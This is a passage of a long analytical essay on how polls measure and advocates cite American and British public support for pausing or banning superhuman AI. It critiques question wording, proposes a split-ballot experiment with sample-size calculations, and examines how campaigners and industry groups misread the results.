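| AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Transforming human society and values | 61% | 66% | 61% | 50% |

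Uncontrollable AI and concentrated power, the two items closest to the control and trust diagnoses, are 1 point apart, well within the survey's margin of error. They are no more than 4 points apart in any of the three groups. High scorers rated every reason more highly than low scorers did, so the quiz separates people by how many good reasons they see, not by whether they worry about the technology or its owners. At least 31% of respondents must have endorsed both items, since 66% and 65% add up to 131%.

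The Future of Life Institute's heading for these ratings states that respondents "cite 'replacement' and 'extinction' as top reasons". But those two lead the concentration of power by a point at most, and respondents rated reasons that the pollster had written, rather than citing their own. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds that a majority chose the top rating, "very good reason", for the risks of extinction and loss of control. (Transformer, a news publication, discloses that the institute donates to its publisher.) So respondents felt strongly about those risks, but Transformer gives no comparable figure for concentrated power.

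Respondents can also rate something as a good reason not to build AI without believing it will happen. Suppose two people both think AI will never escape human control. One might call loss of control a very good reason not to build it because the outcome would be so bad, while the other might call it a bad reason because he thinks it won't happen. The ratings combine how bad an outcome would be with how likely it seems, and respondents weigh the two differently.

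In the Future of Life Institute's full report, 67% of the same respondents called "solving all major scientific challenges" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, slightly more than endorsed any reason against it. Yet only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. People can endorse a reason to build superhuman AI without wanting it built, so the fact that 66% worry about control doesn't show why most Americans don't want it.

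### What the list assumes

A list of reasons to choose from builds in assumptions, just as a preamble does. Most of the six reasons concern what the AI might do or how it might change human life. Only one concerns its developers, and it is about how much power they would gain, not whether they would be careless. Respondents whose reason is that they don't trust developers to be careful won't find it on the list, so they have to choose the nearest substitute.

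The item about power also assumes that whoever creates a superintelligence will be able to use it. Yampolskiy would disagree, because he thinks the creator would lose control along with everyone else. The respondents who endorsed both this reason and "impossible to control" may be unsure which will happen, but they can't consistently expect both to happen fully with the same system.

The pollster did not list unemployment among the reasons not to develop superhuman AI. It did list mass unemployment for expert-level AI, and 61% called it a good reason not to go ahead. The highest-rated reason on that list, AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways, got 64%, and massive concentration of wealth and power got 63%. Unemployment might well have scored as high as the other reasons for superhuman AI if the pollster had included it.

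Respondents were also asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. For both expert-level and superhuman AI, they ranked the companies developing it fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. This ranking may support the trust diagnosis, but people worried about control also have reason to choose scientists, who would judge whether anybody had solved that problem. People with low quiz scores put the companies first for both kinds of AI. About half of them still opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, so some people may want caution and be content for the companies to exercise it.

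One in five adults said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and this answer was most common among people who opposed development under current conditions. Those who gave it may distrust AI companies, but they apparently also distrust professors, journalists and international bodies.

### Concern, worry and extinction

The Future of Life Institute supported its ratings by citing what it called "similar findings" from a YouGov poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). YouGov interviewed 1,132 American adult citizens from 5 to 7 March 2025, with a margin of error of 4 points. In the poll, 74% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, and 37% that it would end the human race.

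People rated extinction and concentrated power almost equally as reasons not to build superhuman AI, but in YouGov's poll twice as many were concerned about concentrated power as about extinction. A likely explanation is that people readily call extinction a good reason to stop, but say they are concerned about it only if they think it might happen.

The 74% and 37% don't measure the sizes of two camps. The item about power came eleventh of the fifteen that YouGov presented together. More respondents were concerned about deepfakes (85%), lost privacy (83%), a "decline of human oversight in decision-making" (79%) and the replacement of jobs (77%). The oversight item is arguably closer to the control diagnosis than the extinction question is, since people could lose control of AI without dying out. A writer who compared it with the item about power could report that Americans worry slightly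 more about control than about companies, while a writer who used the extinction question from the same survey could report the reverse by a wide margin.

The oversight item is ambiguous too. It could describe a superintelligence that ignores its operators, or an insurance company that lets software reject claims without anybody checking. The insurance company hasn't lost control, because it could switch the software off at any time.

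Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll is more informative because it measured worry, expectations and support for a pause in the same people. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. When asked which of several causes was most likely to bring about human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In a separate question, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought it was within 50 years.

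Yet 51% supported a pause. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, so at least 23% of adults supported a pause while worrying little or not at all. At least 29% supported one without thinking extinction from AI even moderately likely within 50 years. These minimums would be exact only if every worried person supported the pause, so the true shares are probably higher. Much of the support for a pause in 2023 therefore came from people who did not expect AI to wipe out humanity.

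The demographic breakdowns also weaken the case that support for a pause comes mainly from people who expect superintelligence. Women supported a pause more than men did, and the oldest adults supported it more than other age groups did. But women and older adults were more sceptical than others that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, and older adults were less likely to expect extinction. These are differences between groups, though, and the women who supported a pause may not be the ones who doubted superhuman AI.

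Rethink Priorities also examined which beliefs were associated with support for a pause, after adjusting for demographics and the other beliefs it measured. Support was higher among people who expected more harm from AI, who worried more, and who thought extinction within 50 years more likely. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Rethink Priorities describes the general expectation of harm as a possible "catch-all" for many concerns. The poll didn't ask about trust in AI companies, so we can't tell whether distrust would have predicted support as well or better.

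Other researchers have studied trust, with mixed results. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) analysed a June 2018 survey and found that trust did not predict support for developing AI, whichever type of organisation people were asked about. In the 2023 data that Bullock and colleagues analysed, people who trusted the industry were less likely to want development slowed. The two studies asked about different things, and the first survey was four years before ChatGPT, so trust in the industry may have begun to matter only later.

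Temperament may matter as well. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which reports on a daily survey of American adults, found that people more willing to take risks in general were more supportive of developing AI. Someone might want a pause on AI because she is cautious in general, without having a theory of what could go wrong.

How many Americans fear extinction from AI depends on how pollsters ask. In the August 2025 polls reported in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could name up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% included robots or AI. Rethink Priorities' earlier poll found 4%, but respondents who thought AI was the second or third most likely cause could not say so. Both figures are compatible with the 37% who were concerned about AI ending the human race in March 2025, because people can be somewhat concerned about AI without ranking it among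 the three most likely causes.

### Reasons in people's own words

Pollsters can avoid suggesting reasons by letting people supply their own. Pew Research Center did this in its survey of 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Pew asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain the main reason in their own words (chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*).

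The website New Space Economy (2025) reports that the most common theme, mentioned by 27% of this group, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Another 18% mentioned inaccurate information, 17% loss of human control, 11% malicious uses such as scams and hacking, and 9% job losses. The 17% who mentioned loss of control amount to about 10% of all adults. By contrast, when the Future of Life Institute suggested uncontrollable AI as a reason not to build superhuman AI, 66% called it a good reason.

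Neither number measures how many people see losing control of AI as a danger. People can endorse ideas on a list that they have never considered, while an open question captures only what comes to mind first. Someone who writes that AI makes people lazy may agree, if asked, that it could also escape control. Pew's question was also about AI in general and its effects on society, and chatbots that do homework are a more natural example of that than superintelligence. Still, the answers show that most Americans who rate AI's risks as high don't think first of losing control of it.

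Jobs rank low in the open answers but high when pollsters mention them. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States and 7% expected it to increase it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

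The two reasons again tied. The wording about control also assumes that AI is under human control now, since it could not otherwise "stay" that way. A respondent who rates keeping AI under human control as very important may be endorsing a sensible precaution rather than reporting a fear.

It can be hard to sort supporters of a ban by their reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and said that people relate to it. If he supported a ban, a pollster could classify his concern as jobs or as control of AI, and either label would be partly right.

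CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a survey that came closer to separating sources of danger. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. The second worry differs from the trust diagnosis, because the people misusing AI might be criminals whom its developers are trying to stop. Americans who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down.

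People might also support a pause or ban because they object to who would profit from AI. UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI*, based on a December 2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults, found that 68% thought AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations". Someone could want to halt AI for that reason while believing that it is perfectly controllable and that its developers are scrupulous about safety.

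### Opinions formed on the spot

Most respondents have thought little about advanced AI, so they may have made up any of these answers because a pollster asked for one. Rethink Priorities raised this problem with its own questions in 2023, saying that further work was needed to ensure that they measured real attitudes rather than "pseudo-opinions".

Some evidence supports the objection. In August 2025, 40% of Americans told YouGov that they did not understand the issues surrounding AI very much or at all. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 27% of those who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions had never used an AI tool. The AI Policy Institute found that support for a ban could be 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative, which is compatible with many people having no settled view of bans.

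The usual reply is that different pollsters keep finding similar majorities at different times. UK Compass makes this argument about regulation, concluding from several British surveys that the consensus "is not an artefact of how you ask the question". The American figures are stable too. In March 2025, 71% wanted more regulation of AI, and 75% did in YouGov's spring 2026 survey. In both surveys, 54% described themselves as cautious about AI and 47% as concerned. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was 65% in Britain in December 2025 and 64% in the United States in October 2026.

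People answering at random would not favor restraint so consistently, so the reply works against the strongest version of the objection. It works less well against a weaker version, in which people have a real but vague inclination to be careful and improvise everything else. Such people would produce steady majorities for regulation but large swings in support between different versions of a ban. Stable totals can also hide changes in individual answers, because the percentage stays the same if as many people switch from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". A pollster would have to interview the same people twice to detect those changes.

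Different polling questions can each get consistent answers over time and still give different pictures of public opinion. *Support for AI Development* found that Americans' attitudes moved little during 2024, with a slight drift against AI, and concluded that rapid progress had not yet created a desire for a pause. But polls that asked about a pause directly had been finding majorities or pluralities for one since the spring of 2023. The consistency of the answers does not show which kind of question better captures what people want.

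Even if people really want restraint, they may come up with their reasons only when asked. Someone who has felt uneasy about AI for years may never have considered whether the problem is the technology or the companies. They agree with whichever explanation a pollster offers because it fits how they already feel. The recurring majorities are therefore evidence that people are uneasy about AI, but they don't show why.

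A later Rethink Priorities survey supports this picture. Between February and April 2025, the organization asked about 2,800 American adults how far they agreed with various positions on AI, including that AI poses severe dangers and that people should focus on ethical problems such as bias rather than on more speculative harms. Advocates of these two positions have often treated each other as rivals, yet respondents who agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other. A separate group saw a version of the ethics position that didn't play down speculative harms, and they agreed with it more, averaging 1.4 rather than 1.0 on a scale from −3 to 3. Respondents seem to have been expressing broad concern about AI rather than taking sides in an argument between experts. The control and trust diagnoses may be just as hard to tell apart in the public's answers.

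### An experiment that takes reasons away

To separate the diagnoses, a pollster could describe a situation in which one of them is false. Each respondent would read one of four versions of a short description, chosen at random:

> *This text is invented.* A company wants to build AI that is smarter than humans. Independent scientists have found [**a reliable way** / **no reliable way**] to control such AI. The company has a record of [**following safety rules even when this costs it money** / **breaking safety rules to save money**]. Would you support or oppose a government ban on building this AI?

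Researchers call this a two-by-two design because it varies two things, each with two values. It would give different results for populations that look the same in an ordinary poll. Here are four invented populations of 100 people each, with the number who would support a ban under each version if everyone accepted what they read. In each of the first three, 18 people want a ban because of jobs, whichever description they read.

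| Invented population | Controllable AI, reliable company | Controllable AI, unreliable company | Uncontrollable AI, reliable company | Uncontrollable AI, unreliable company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 care only about control, 22 only about the company | 18 | 40 | 42 | 64 |
| 46 want a ban if either problem exists | 18 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 46 want a ban only if both problems exist | 18 | 18 | 18 | 64 |
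| 64 want a ban regardless | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

A poll that used only the last version would report 64% support in every population. The other versions show what that support depends on. In the first population, describing the company as unreliable adds 22 supporters whether or not the AI is controllable. In the second, it adds 46 if the AI is controllable and none if it isn't, because those 46 people already want a ban when the AI is uncontrollable. In the third, it adds supporters only if the AI is also uncontrollable.

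Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction, and calculate it by subtracting one effect from the other. It is zero in the first population, −46 points in the second and +46 in the third. It is also zero in the fourth, but neither description has any effect there, which would suggest that people want a ban for other reasons or out of general caution.

Some respondents won't believe the descriptions. Anyone persuaded by Yampolskiy would dismiss the claim that scientists had found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, and many people would doubt that any technology company puts rules before money. The pollster should ask afterwards whether respondents thought the AI in the description could be controlled and whether the company could be trusted. If few people believed the reassuring versions, the pollster should attribute a small effect to the failed descriptions rather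 than conclude that the reasons didn't matter.

The experiment measures what would matter to people, not what they now believe. Someone might want a ban on uncontrollable AI but feel sure that scientists will soon learn to control it. To measure existing beliefs, the pollster could ask a separate random group, who had not read any of the descriptions, whether they expect scientists to find a way to control AI and whether they expect companies to use it.

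Pollsters could then use follow-up questions to take reasons away one at a time, asking people who support a ban whether they would still want it if independent scientists agreed that the AI was controllable, if a public laboratory built it instead of a company, or if it created as many jobs as it destroyed. Somebody who drops her support only after the first question probably holds the control diagnosis, while somebody who keeps it after all three has a different objection or simply doesn't want the technology. However, people are not very good at predicting when they will change their minds, and some will keep supporting a ban to be consistent with their earlier answer. The follow-ups would therefore be useful alongside the experiment but a poor replacement for it.

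*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public and AI researchers to imagine that they worked at a technology company and believed its largest model had come to have subjective experience. The experiment varied what participants read about safeguards, and they answered on a scale from strong opposition to strong support. Among the public, about 60% were opposed in the version without safeguards, compared with 34% in the baseline version. With roughly 250 people in each group, that 26-point gap is far too large to be chance. The scenario concerned AI that might have feelings rather than AI that might be dangerous, but the result shows that a brief description of precautions can change many people's answers.

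Heinrich and Witko (2024) varied a reason given for regulating AI. According to Bullock and colleagues' summary, presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Concern about jobs is a reason for restraint that belongs to neither diagnosis, and it evidently mattered more to some respondents than to others.

### How many people it would take

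The number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference between them is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares supporting a ban and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a 5-point difference centred on 60%, say 57.5% against 62.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.479 / 0.0025, or about 1,500 people per group.

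The two-by-two design can test both effects with one sample. With 3,000 respondents, 1,500 would read that the AI is controllable and 1,500 that it isn't. The same 3,000 would also be split evenly between those who read about a reliable company and those who read about an unreliable one.

Detecting an interaction takes many more people because the estimate combines results from four groups, each affected by chance. The formula for the size of each group becomes 7.84 × 4 × 0.24 / d², where 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4. For a 5-point interaction (d = 0.05), that is about 3,000 people per group, or 12,000 in all. Weighting would raise the number further.

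An interaction of 46 points, as in two of the invented populations, would be obvious in a much smaller survey. But if only one respondent in ten accepted the descriptions as written, the interaction would shrink to about 5 points. An interaction would have to be about 17 points or more for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with 250 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A sample of 12,000 is large but not unrealistic. YouGov's first poll about a pause was larger.

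## How do advocates on each side cite the majorities?

Advocates mostly cite real majorities, but they often claim that people want more than the question offered. Some campaigners for a ban present people who want to wait as rejecting superintelligence, and some advocates of regulation present people who distrust companies as opposing AI. Industry-backed groups have published favourable polls on AI's benefits, competition with China and the burden of fifty sets of state laws, but they seem to have asked voters little about a pause or ban.

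### Campaigners for a pause or ban

In the press release for the October 2025 statement, Hardin wrote that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in, citing the Future of Life Institute's own poll. Strong public buy-in is one of the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban. The poll supports Hardin's claim, since its analysts classed only 16% of adults as "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions, and 64% as "not bought in".

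Going by the same answers, buy-in could grow if scientists confirmed that superhuman AI was safe and controllable. About 34% of adults wanted it developed once that was confirmed. If they kept to their answer, they would join the 16% to make about half the public, while the 30% who said "never" would still object. Meeting the statement's first condition would therefore help considerably to meet the second. It is unclear whether half the country amounts to "strong" buy-in, because the statement sets no threshold and no method for measuring it.

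Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed much more in the release: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He seems to have taken the 5% who wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible" and counted everyone else as opposed to a race. But that group includes about 11% who chose development through normal business processes, which is hard to distinguish from a race when the businesses are competing, and 20% whom the analysts classed as neither bought in nor not bought in. Tegmark could accurately have said that 64% didn't want superhuman AI built under current conditions.

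Hardin describes the same 5% as supporters of "unregulated development", although the option they chose was about speed. In a separate item, 39% of people with low scores on the institute's quiz supported unrestricted development. If more than about one in eight adults scored low, those supporters alone would make up more than 5% of the public.

ControlAI wrote of its January 2025 poll that British citizens "overwhelmingly favor halting the quick development of superintelligence", citing a figure of 73%. The word "quick" matters because 60% in the same poll supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, so at least 13% wanted to halt quick development but did not support the prohibition. Each proposal had majority support, but only the weaker one, halting quick development, came close to overwhelming support.

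The most popular proposal was milder still. ControlAI lists it as "a safety regime for AI development", with 87% support. BGR's opinion piece about the poll, *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*, reports 87% support for a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. If both figures come from the same question, a reader of ControlAI's summary could easily think that people wanted proof before development, a much stricter requirement.

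ControlAI concluded from these results that the government had a mandate for "surgical" regulation of the most capable systems, and did not use them to demand a ban. It reported 71% support for licensing and 74% for giving Britain's AI Safety Institute the powers of a regulator. The conclusion was reasonable, since both proposals were more popular than prohibiting smarter-than-human AI.

British parliamentarians have used the polls less than one might expect. According to BGR, 16 lawmakers from the two main parties signed a statement that accompanied ControlAI's poll. In the passage BGR quotes, they warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and ask for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they cite no poll result and do not call for a moratorium.

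Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, called for a moratorium early in 2026. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he cites no poll, although he twice mentions ControlAI with approval. He relies on warnings from the head of MI5 and the AI Security Institute that people could lose control of AI, and adds that companies have abandoned caution because each fears its competitors. He appeals to public opinion only when he says that "citizens" have joined the experts demanding a prohibition and that the experts want strong public buy-in.

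American politicians have a more direct poll to cite. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with support from 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans.

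As Common Dreams describes it, the poll question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban and allowed only one answer. Respondents who wanted the pause but thought the ban excessive had to decide which mattered more. Supporters of the bill can cite the 68% as backing for the whole package, but not for the permanent ban alone.

The bill's definition also contains a view of the risk. Common Dreams reports that it covers programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. As with ControlAI's item about AI that could break out, a developer confident that she could control her product could argue that the ban didn't cover it. The poll results also don't show why voters supported the bill. The article presents two possible reasons alongside the poll. Sanders warns that AI could "escape our control", while Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic,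 accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

### Advocates of binding rules for companies

Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy organisation, collected about two dozen polls in a memo for lawmakers, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). The memo cites the AI Policy Institute's finding that 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI as evidence that Americans reject self-regulation by the industry, which is a fair reading. The case for binding rules also requires evidence that voters want a regulator, and the memo reports alongside the 82% figure that 56% supported a federal agency.

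The largest majority in the memo is the 97% of Americans who told Gallup that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. It is also the least useful, because nearly everyone in the debate could agree with that statement, including a company that wants one light set of federal rules and a campaigner who wants superintelligence banned.

Public Citizen draws a broader conclusion from a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll than the question supports. In a memo heading, it states that Americans reject the idea that "Competition with China Justifies Leaving AI Unregulated". Voters chose between "taking a careful, controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, and 75% in each party chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries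 could use against the United States, so a voter who cared only about beating China could also choose it. TIME, which published the poll first, also reported it as scepticism about racing China without domestic regulation.

Republicans were less united when a question stated a possible downside of safety. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported that 54% of Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement preferred to make AI safe and well regulated even if China developed it faster. Those who did identify with the movement were evenly split, at 42% each, between safety and developing AI as quickly as possible.

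Advocates also cite polls from the other camp. Public Citizen cites one by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, which found that 79% of Americans wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Public Citizen repeats the poll's percentages but omits ITIF's (2026) caution that most Americans hadn't engaged deeply with these issues. Of the 1,976 adults surveyed, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War that prompted the questions.

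The AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* framework often appears beside the 82% figure. Sumability, a news summary site, presents the framework as a way to address the concerns voters expressed in the poll. The framework and the poll both came out in August 2023, so the framework was probably not a reply to the poll. Its argument for binding rules, including making companies prove that their systems are safe, is based on companies' past conduct. Many voters in the poll share its distrust of companies, which helps politically but does not show that the proposed rules would work.

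Sumability's page also summarises an unnamed poll in which 62% of voters wanted the technology industry to lead on AI regulation because they distrusted the government. Without the pollster's name or the question wording, this is very weak evidence. It does illustrate the difficulty of basing a policy on distrust, since an opponent can usually find a poll in which people distrust the proposed alternative.

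Some advocates of regulation use polls to warn politicians about elections. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports results from ten congressional districts and from a February 2026 survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states. Its headline is that "battleground" voters want AI guardrails. Public Citizen similarly cites a 2024 result that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". That question includes a reason for the policy, and it isolates one issue, while a candidate in a real election also belongs to a party and has views on taxes and abortion.

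### Polls from industry-backed groups

Opponents of pauses and strict rules have plenty of money for polling. According to Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a coalition of AI companies and others launched Leading the Future to promote American AI leadership. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that the group is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and that it planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterms. An offshoot called Build American AI would run advertisements favouring federal rather than state regulation.

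Published polls on a pause or ban are hard to find from either group, or from Chamber of Progress, the American Edge Project or the Abundance Institute, which also argue for lighter rules. They may have polled on the question privately, but the published polls from this side mostly concern other matters.

Build American AI commissioned the pollster HarrisX to survey more than 2,000 voters in 2026. Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026) reports that 56% had a favourable view of the benefits AI can provide, 72% agreed that it could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks, and 61% believed it could help cure disease. These items describe AI by its benefits, as some campaigners' items describe it by its dangers. A person can agree that AI could help cure disease and still want superintelligence banned.

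The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while 18% were more excited. In the other sample, 56% had a favourable view of AI's benefits. If both samples represent the same electorate, at least 38% of voters held that view without being more excited than concerned. The two figures are compatible, and each side can quote its 56% accurately.

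The fullest industry questionnaire comes from TechNet, a network of technology executives. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted with 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November 2025, describes the danger that another country will get ahead and contains neither the control diagnosis nor the trust diagnosis. One question asks how concerned voters are that "this fragmented system of AI laws" will make it harder to beat adversaries like China, and 67% were concerned. The question presupposes that the system is fragmented and that the United States is trying to beat China, since even a voter who answers "not at all concerned" accepts both claims.

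In its announcement of the results, TechNet (2025) changed several of them slightly.

| Claim in the announcement | What voters answered |
|---|---|
| 75% want a single national AI policy | They chose between one national policy and "50 individual states mandating" their own, with no "not sure" option. 71% chose the national policy at first, and 75% when asked again "after learning more". |
| 68% agree that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI | They agreed that those authorities "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to identify vulnerabilities and should not set "national security standards". |
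| Americans overwhelmingly prefer Congress to lead, "not individual states" | They chose between Congress (49%), the president (17%) and someone else (14%), whichever of national or state policy they preferred. |

Voters chose a policy twice, and in between they answered about a dozen questions, most of which gave reasons to dislike separate state laws. Support for a national policy rose only 4 points, from 71%, so TechNet could have cited the first result and made nearly the same case.

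The questionnaire also contains a split-ballot experiment, which the announcement omits. Half the respondents were asked about "individual states" controlling AI development for the whole country, and 64% agreed that they should not be able to. The other half were asked about "large states like California or Texas", and 60% agreed. That 4-point difference is just within the margin of error, but the rise in disagreement, from about 17% to 23%, exceeds it. Naming California and Texas seems to have made TechNet's position slightly less popular, perhaps because some respondents live there.

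Other groups cite polls that appear to show the opposite. The AI Policy Institute calls overriding state AI laws the weakest proposal in its June 2026 survey, because only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI. But another 50% would let states regulate only until Congress passes a law. Together, 66% chose an option that seems to end with federal rules, close to TechNet's 71%. TechNet did not offer a temporary role for the states, and the AI Policy Institute's label does not reflect how many respondents chose one.

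None of this bears much on a pause or ban. The voters TechNet polled favoured a single national policy without being told how strict it would be. That policy could be a ban on superintelligence or a law that left companies almost entirely alone.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that works on state policy, drew a stronger conclusion from its February 2025 survey of 1,170 likely voters. Its *Keeping America at the Forefront of AI Innovation* claims that Americans "reject broad, reactionary restrictions" that could stifle American leadership. None of the survey questions, printed in *Voters Weigh in on AI and America’s Future*, proposes such a restriction. One asks whether voters want more or less government regulation of AI. Four others ask whether it should be easier or harder for companies to develop AI for a named purpose, such as helping researchers "find cures for rare diseases" or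 reducing the cost of groceries.

These four questions include the benefit in their description of the AI, so a respondent who answers "more difficult" seems to be obstructing a cure. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could answer "easier" without contradicting themselves. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the October 2025 statement, said in Hardin's press release that people should rapidly develop AI tools that help cure diseases, but not smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

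America's New Majority Project (2024) asked respondents to choose between developing AI "as quickly as possible" and limiting its development. Its chart title gives a "15% increase" in preference for rapid development among the coalition of voters it calls the New Majority, after respondents had considered the threat of China leading in AI. Even then, only a third of all respondents chose rapid development, which the title omits.

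Another argument against a ban is that the public doesn't want one. In *Poll*, the May 2026 story about Trump voters, a commentator concludes that Americans "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down". The story reports his remark just after the figures on safety and speed, but those figures aren't evidence for his claim, because respondents were choosing between careful and fast development, and neither option would have shut anything down. He may still be right, since very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely when YouGov surveyed them for CBS in September 2026.

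### The argument that a ban is futile

The BGR article accepts that 60% of British adults want smarter-than-human AI prohibited but argues that they are wasting their time. It says other countries will build it if Britain bans it, and predicts that the major powers would fund secret programmes even if they all agreed to a ban. It also says ordinary developers might build a superintelligence by accident, citing researchers who had just spent less than $50 to train a model that the article describes as equal to one of OpenAI's.

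A poll can't answer this objection, which is about whether a ban would work rather than whether people want one. The argument from the model's low price is the weaker part. The researchers trained their model using existing AI programs, so the low price depended on work that somebody else had already paid for. Nor does it show that amateurs could go beyond the most advanced systems. The point about Britain acting alone is harder to dismiss. ControlAI's 2023 poll found 60% support for an international treaty, but its summary of the 2025 poll doesn't mention what other countries would do. A pollster could ask supporters whether they would still want a British ban if China and the United States kept building.

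Hunt answers the general objection with the history of arms control. Governments agreed to restrict nuclear and chemical weapons when they were deeply suspicious of one another, and he thinks those agreements made the world safer despite their flaws. The BGR writer cites nuclear weapons to argue the opposite, saying that countries built them first and agreed not to use them only after seeing what they could do.

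His views also show the risk of guessing people's reasons from the policies they support. He doesn't trust technology chief executives (only 9% of respondents in the ControlAI poll trusted them to act in the public interest). He also doubts that people could contain a superintelligence, because he believes no law could prevent it from trying to escape. Yet he writes, "I don't want anything banned." He supports proof of safety before release and expects superintelligence to bring breakthroughs in medicine.

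People who want AI stopped can also think it is too late. According to Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, most readers who commented on its 2025 poll about halting AI thought humanity had gone too far to even consider delaying it. In a survey about a ban, someone who holds both views might answer "support" because she wants one or "oppose" because she thinks it pointless.

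### A result that both sides can quote

The AI Policy Institute concluded in June 2026 that the 63% of voters who chose a ban over no regulation were mainly rejecting the lack of regulation. Campaigners for a ban can quote the 63%. Opponents can quote the institute's interpretation and the 21% who chose the ban over guardrails.

Each side has to omit some of the findings. The campaigners leave out that most voters preferred guardrails when guardrails were an option. An industry group that cites the 21% leaves out that the guardrails were mandatory and that very few voters preferred no regulation to them. The institute can use every result because it favours the policy in the middle. It opens its report by saying that most voters support safe deployment rather than "an outright ban or a total laissez-faire approach".

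### Four recurring errors

Dropping the condition from a conditional ban is a common error, and the phrase "outright ban", which the institute also uses in its charts, leaves out the condition of proof of safety. Campaigners exaggerate what voters accepted if they cite the chart's 63% as support for an outright ban. Opponents who cite the 66% to 21% result as a defeat for an outright ban understate their own case, because voters preferred guardrails even to a ban that was meant to be temporary.

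Advocates also add those who would wait for proof of safety to those who said "never", and treat the total as a rejection of the technology. Hardin, for example, headlined a press release with the claim that the poll "Shows Americans Don't Want" superintelligence. The total supports the claim that 64% of adults don't want it built under current conditions, but only 30% rejected it for good.

Nolan (2025) made the reverse mistake in her Fortune article, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. She reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is "provably safe and controllable", which counts the 30% who said "never" as people waiting for proof. The institute's publicity had used the same wording, so she may have trusted it. Transformer avoided both errors by reporting the two groups separately.

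Advocates can also treat distrust of AI companies as opposition to the technology. Public Citizen opens its memo by claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", and links the turn against AI to the recklessness of AI companies. The polls it cites show overwhelming distrust of executives and strong support for regulation, but they do not show that most voters oppose developing AI. In one, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and in another, 76% thought people needed to keep up with AI's advance. The closest evidence for the opening claim is the Future of Life Institute's finding that 57% opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, but most of those people only wanted to wait for proof of safety.

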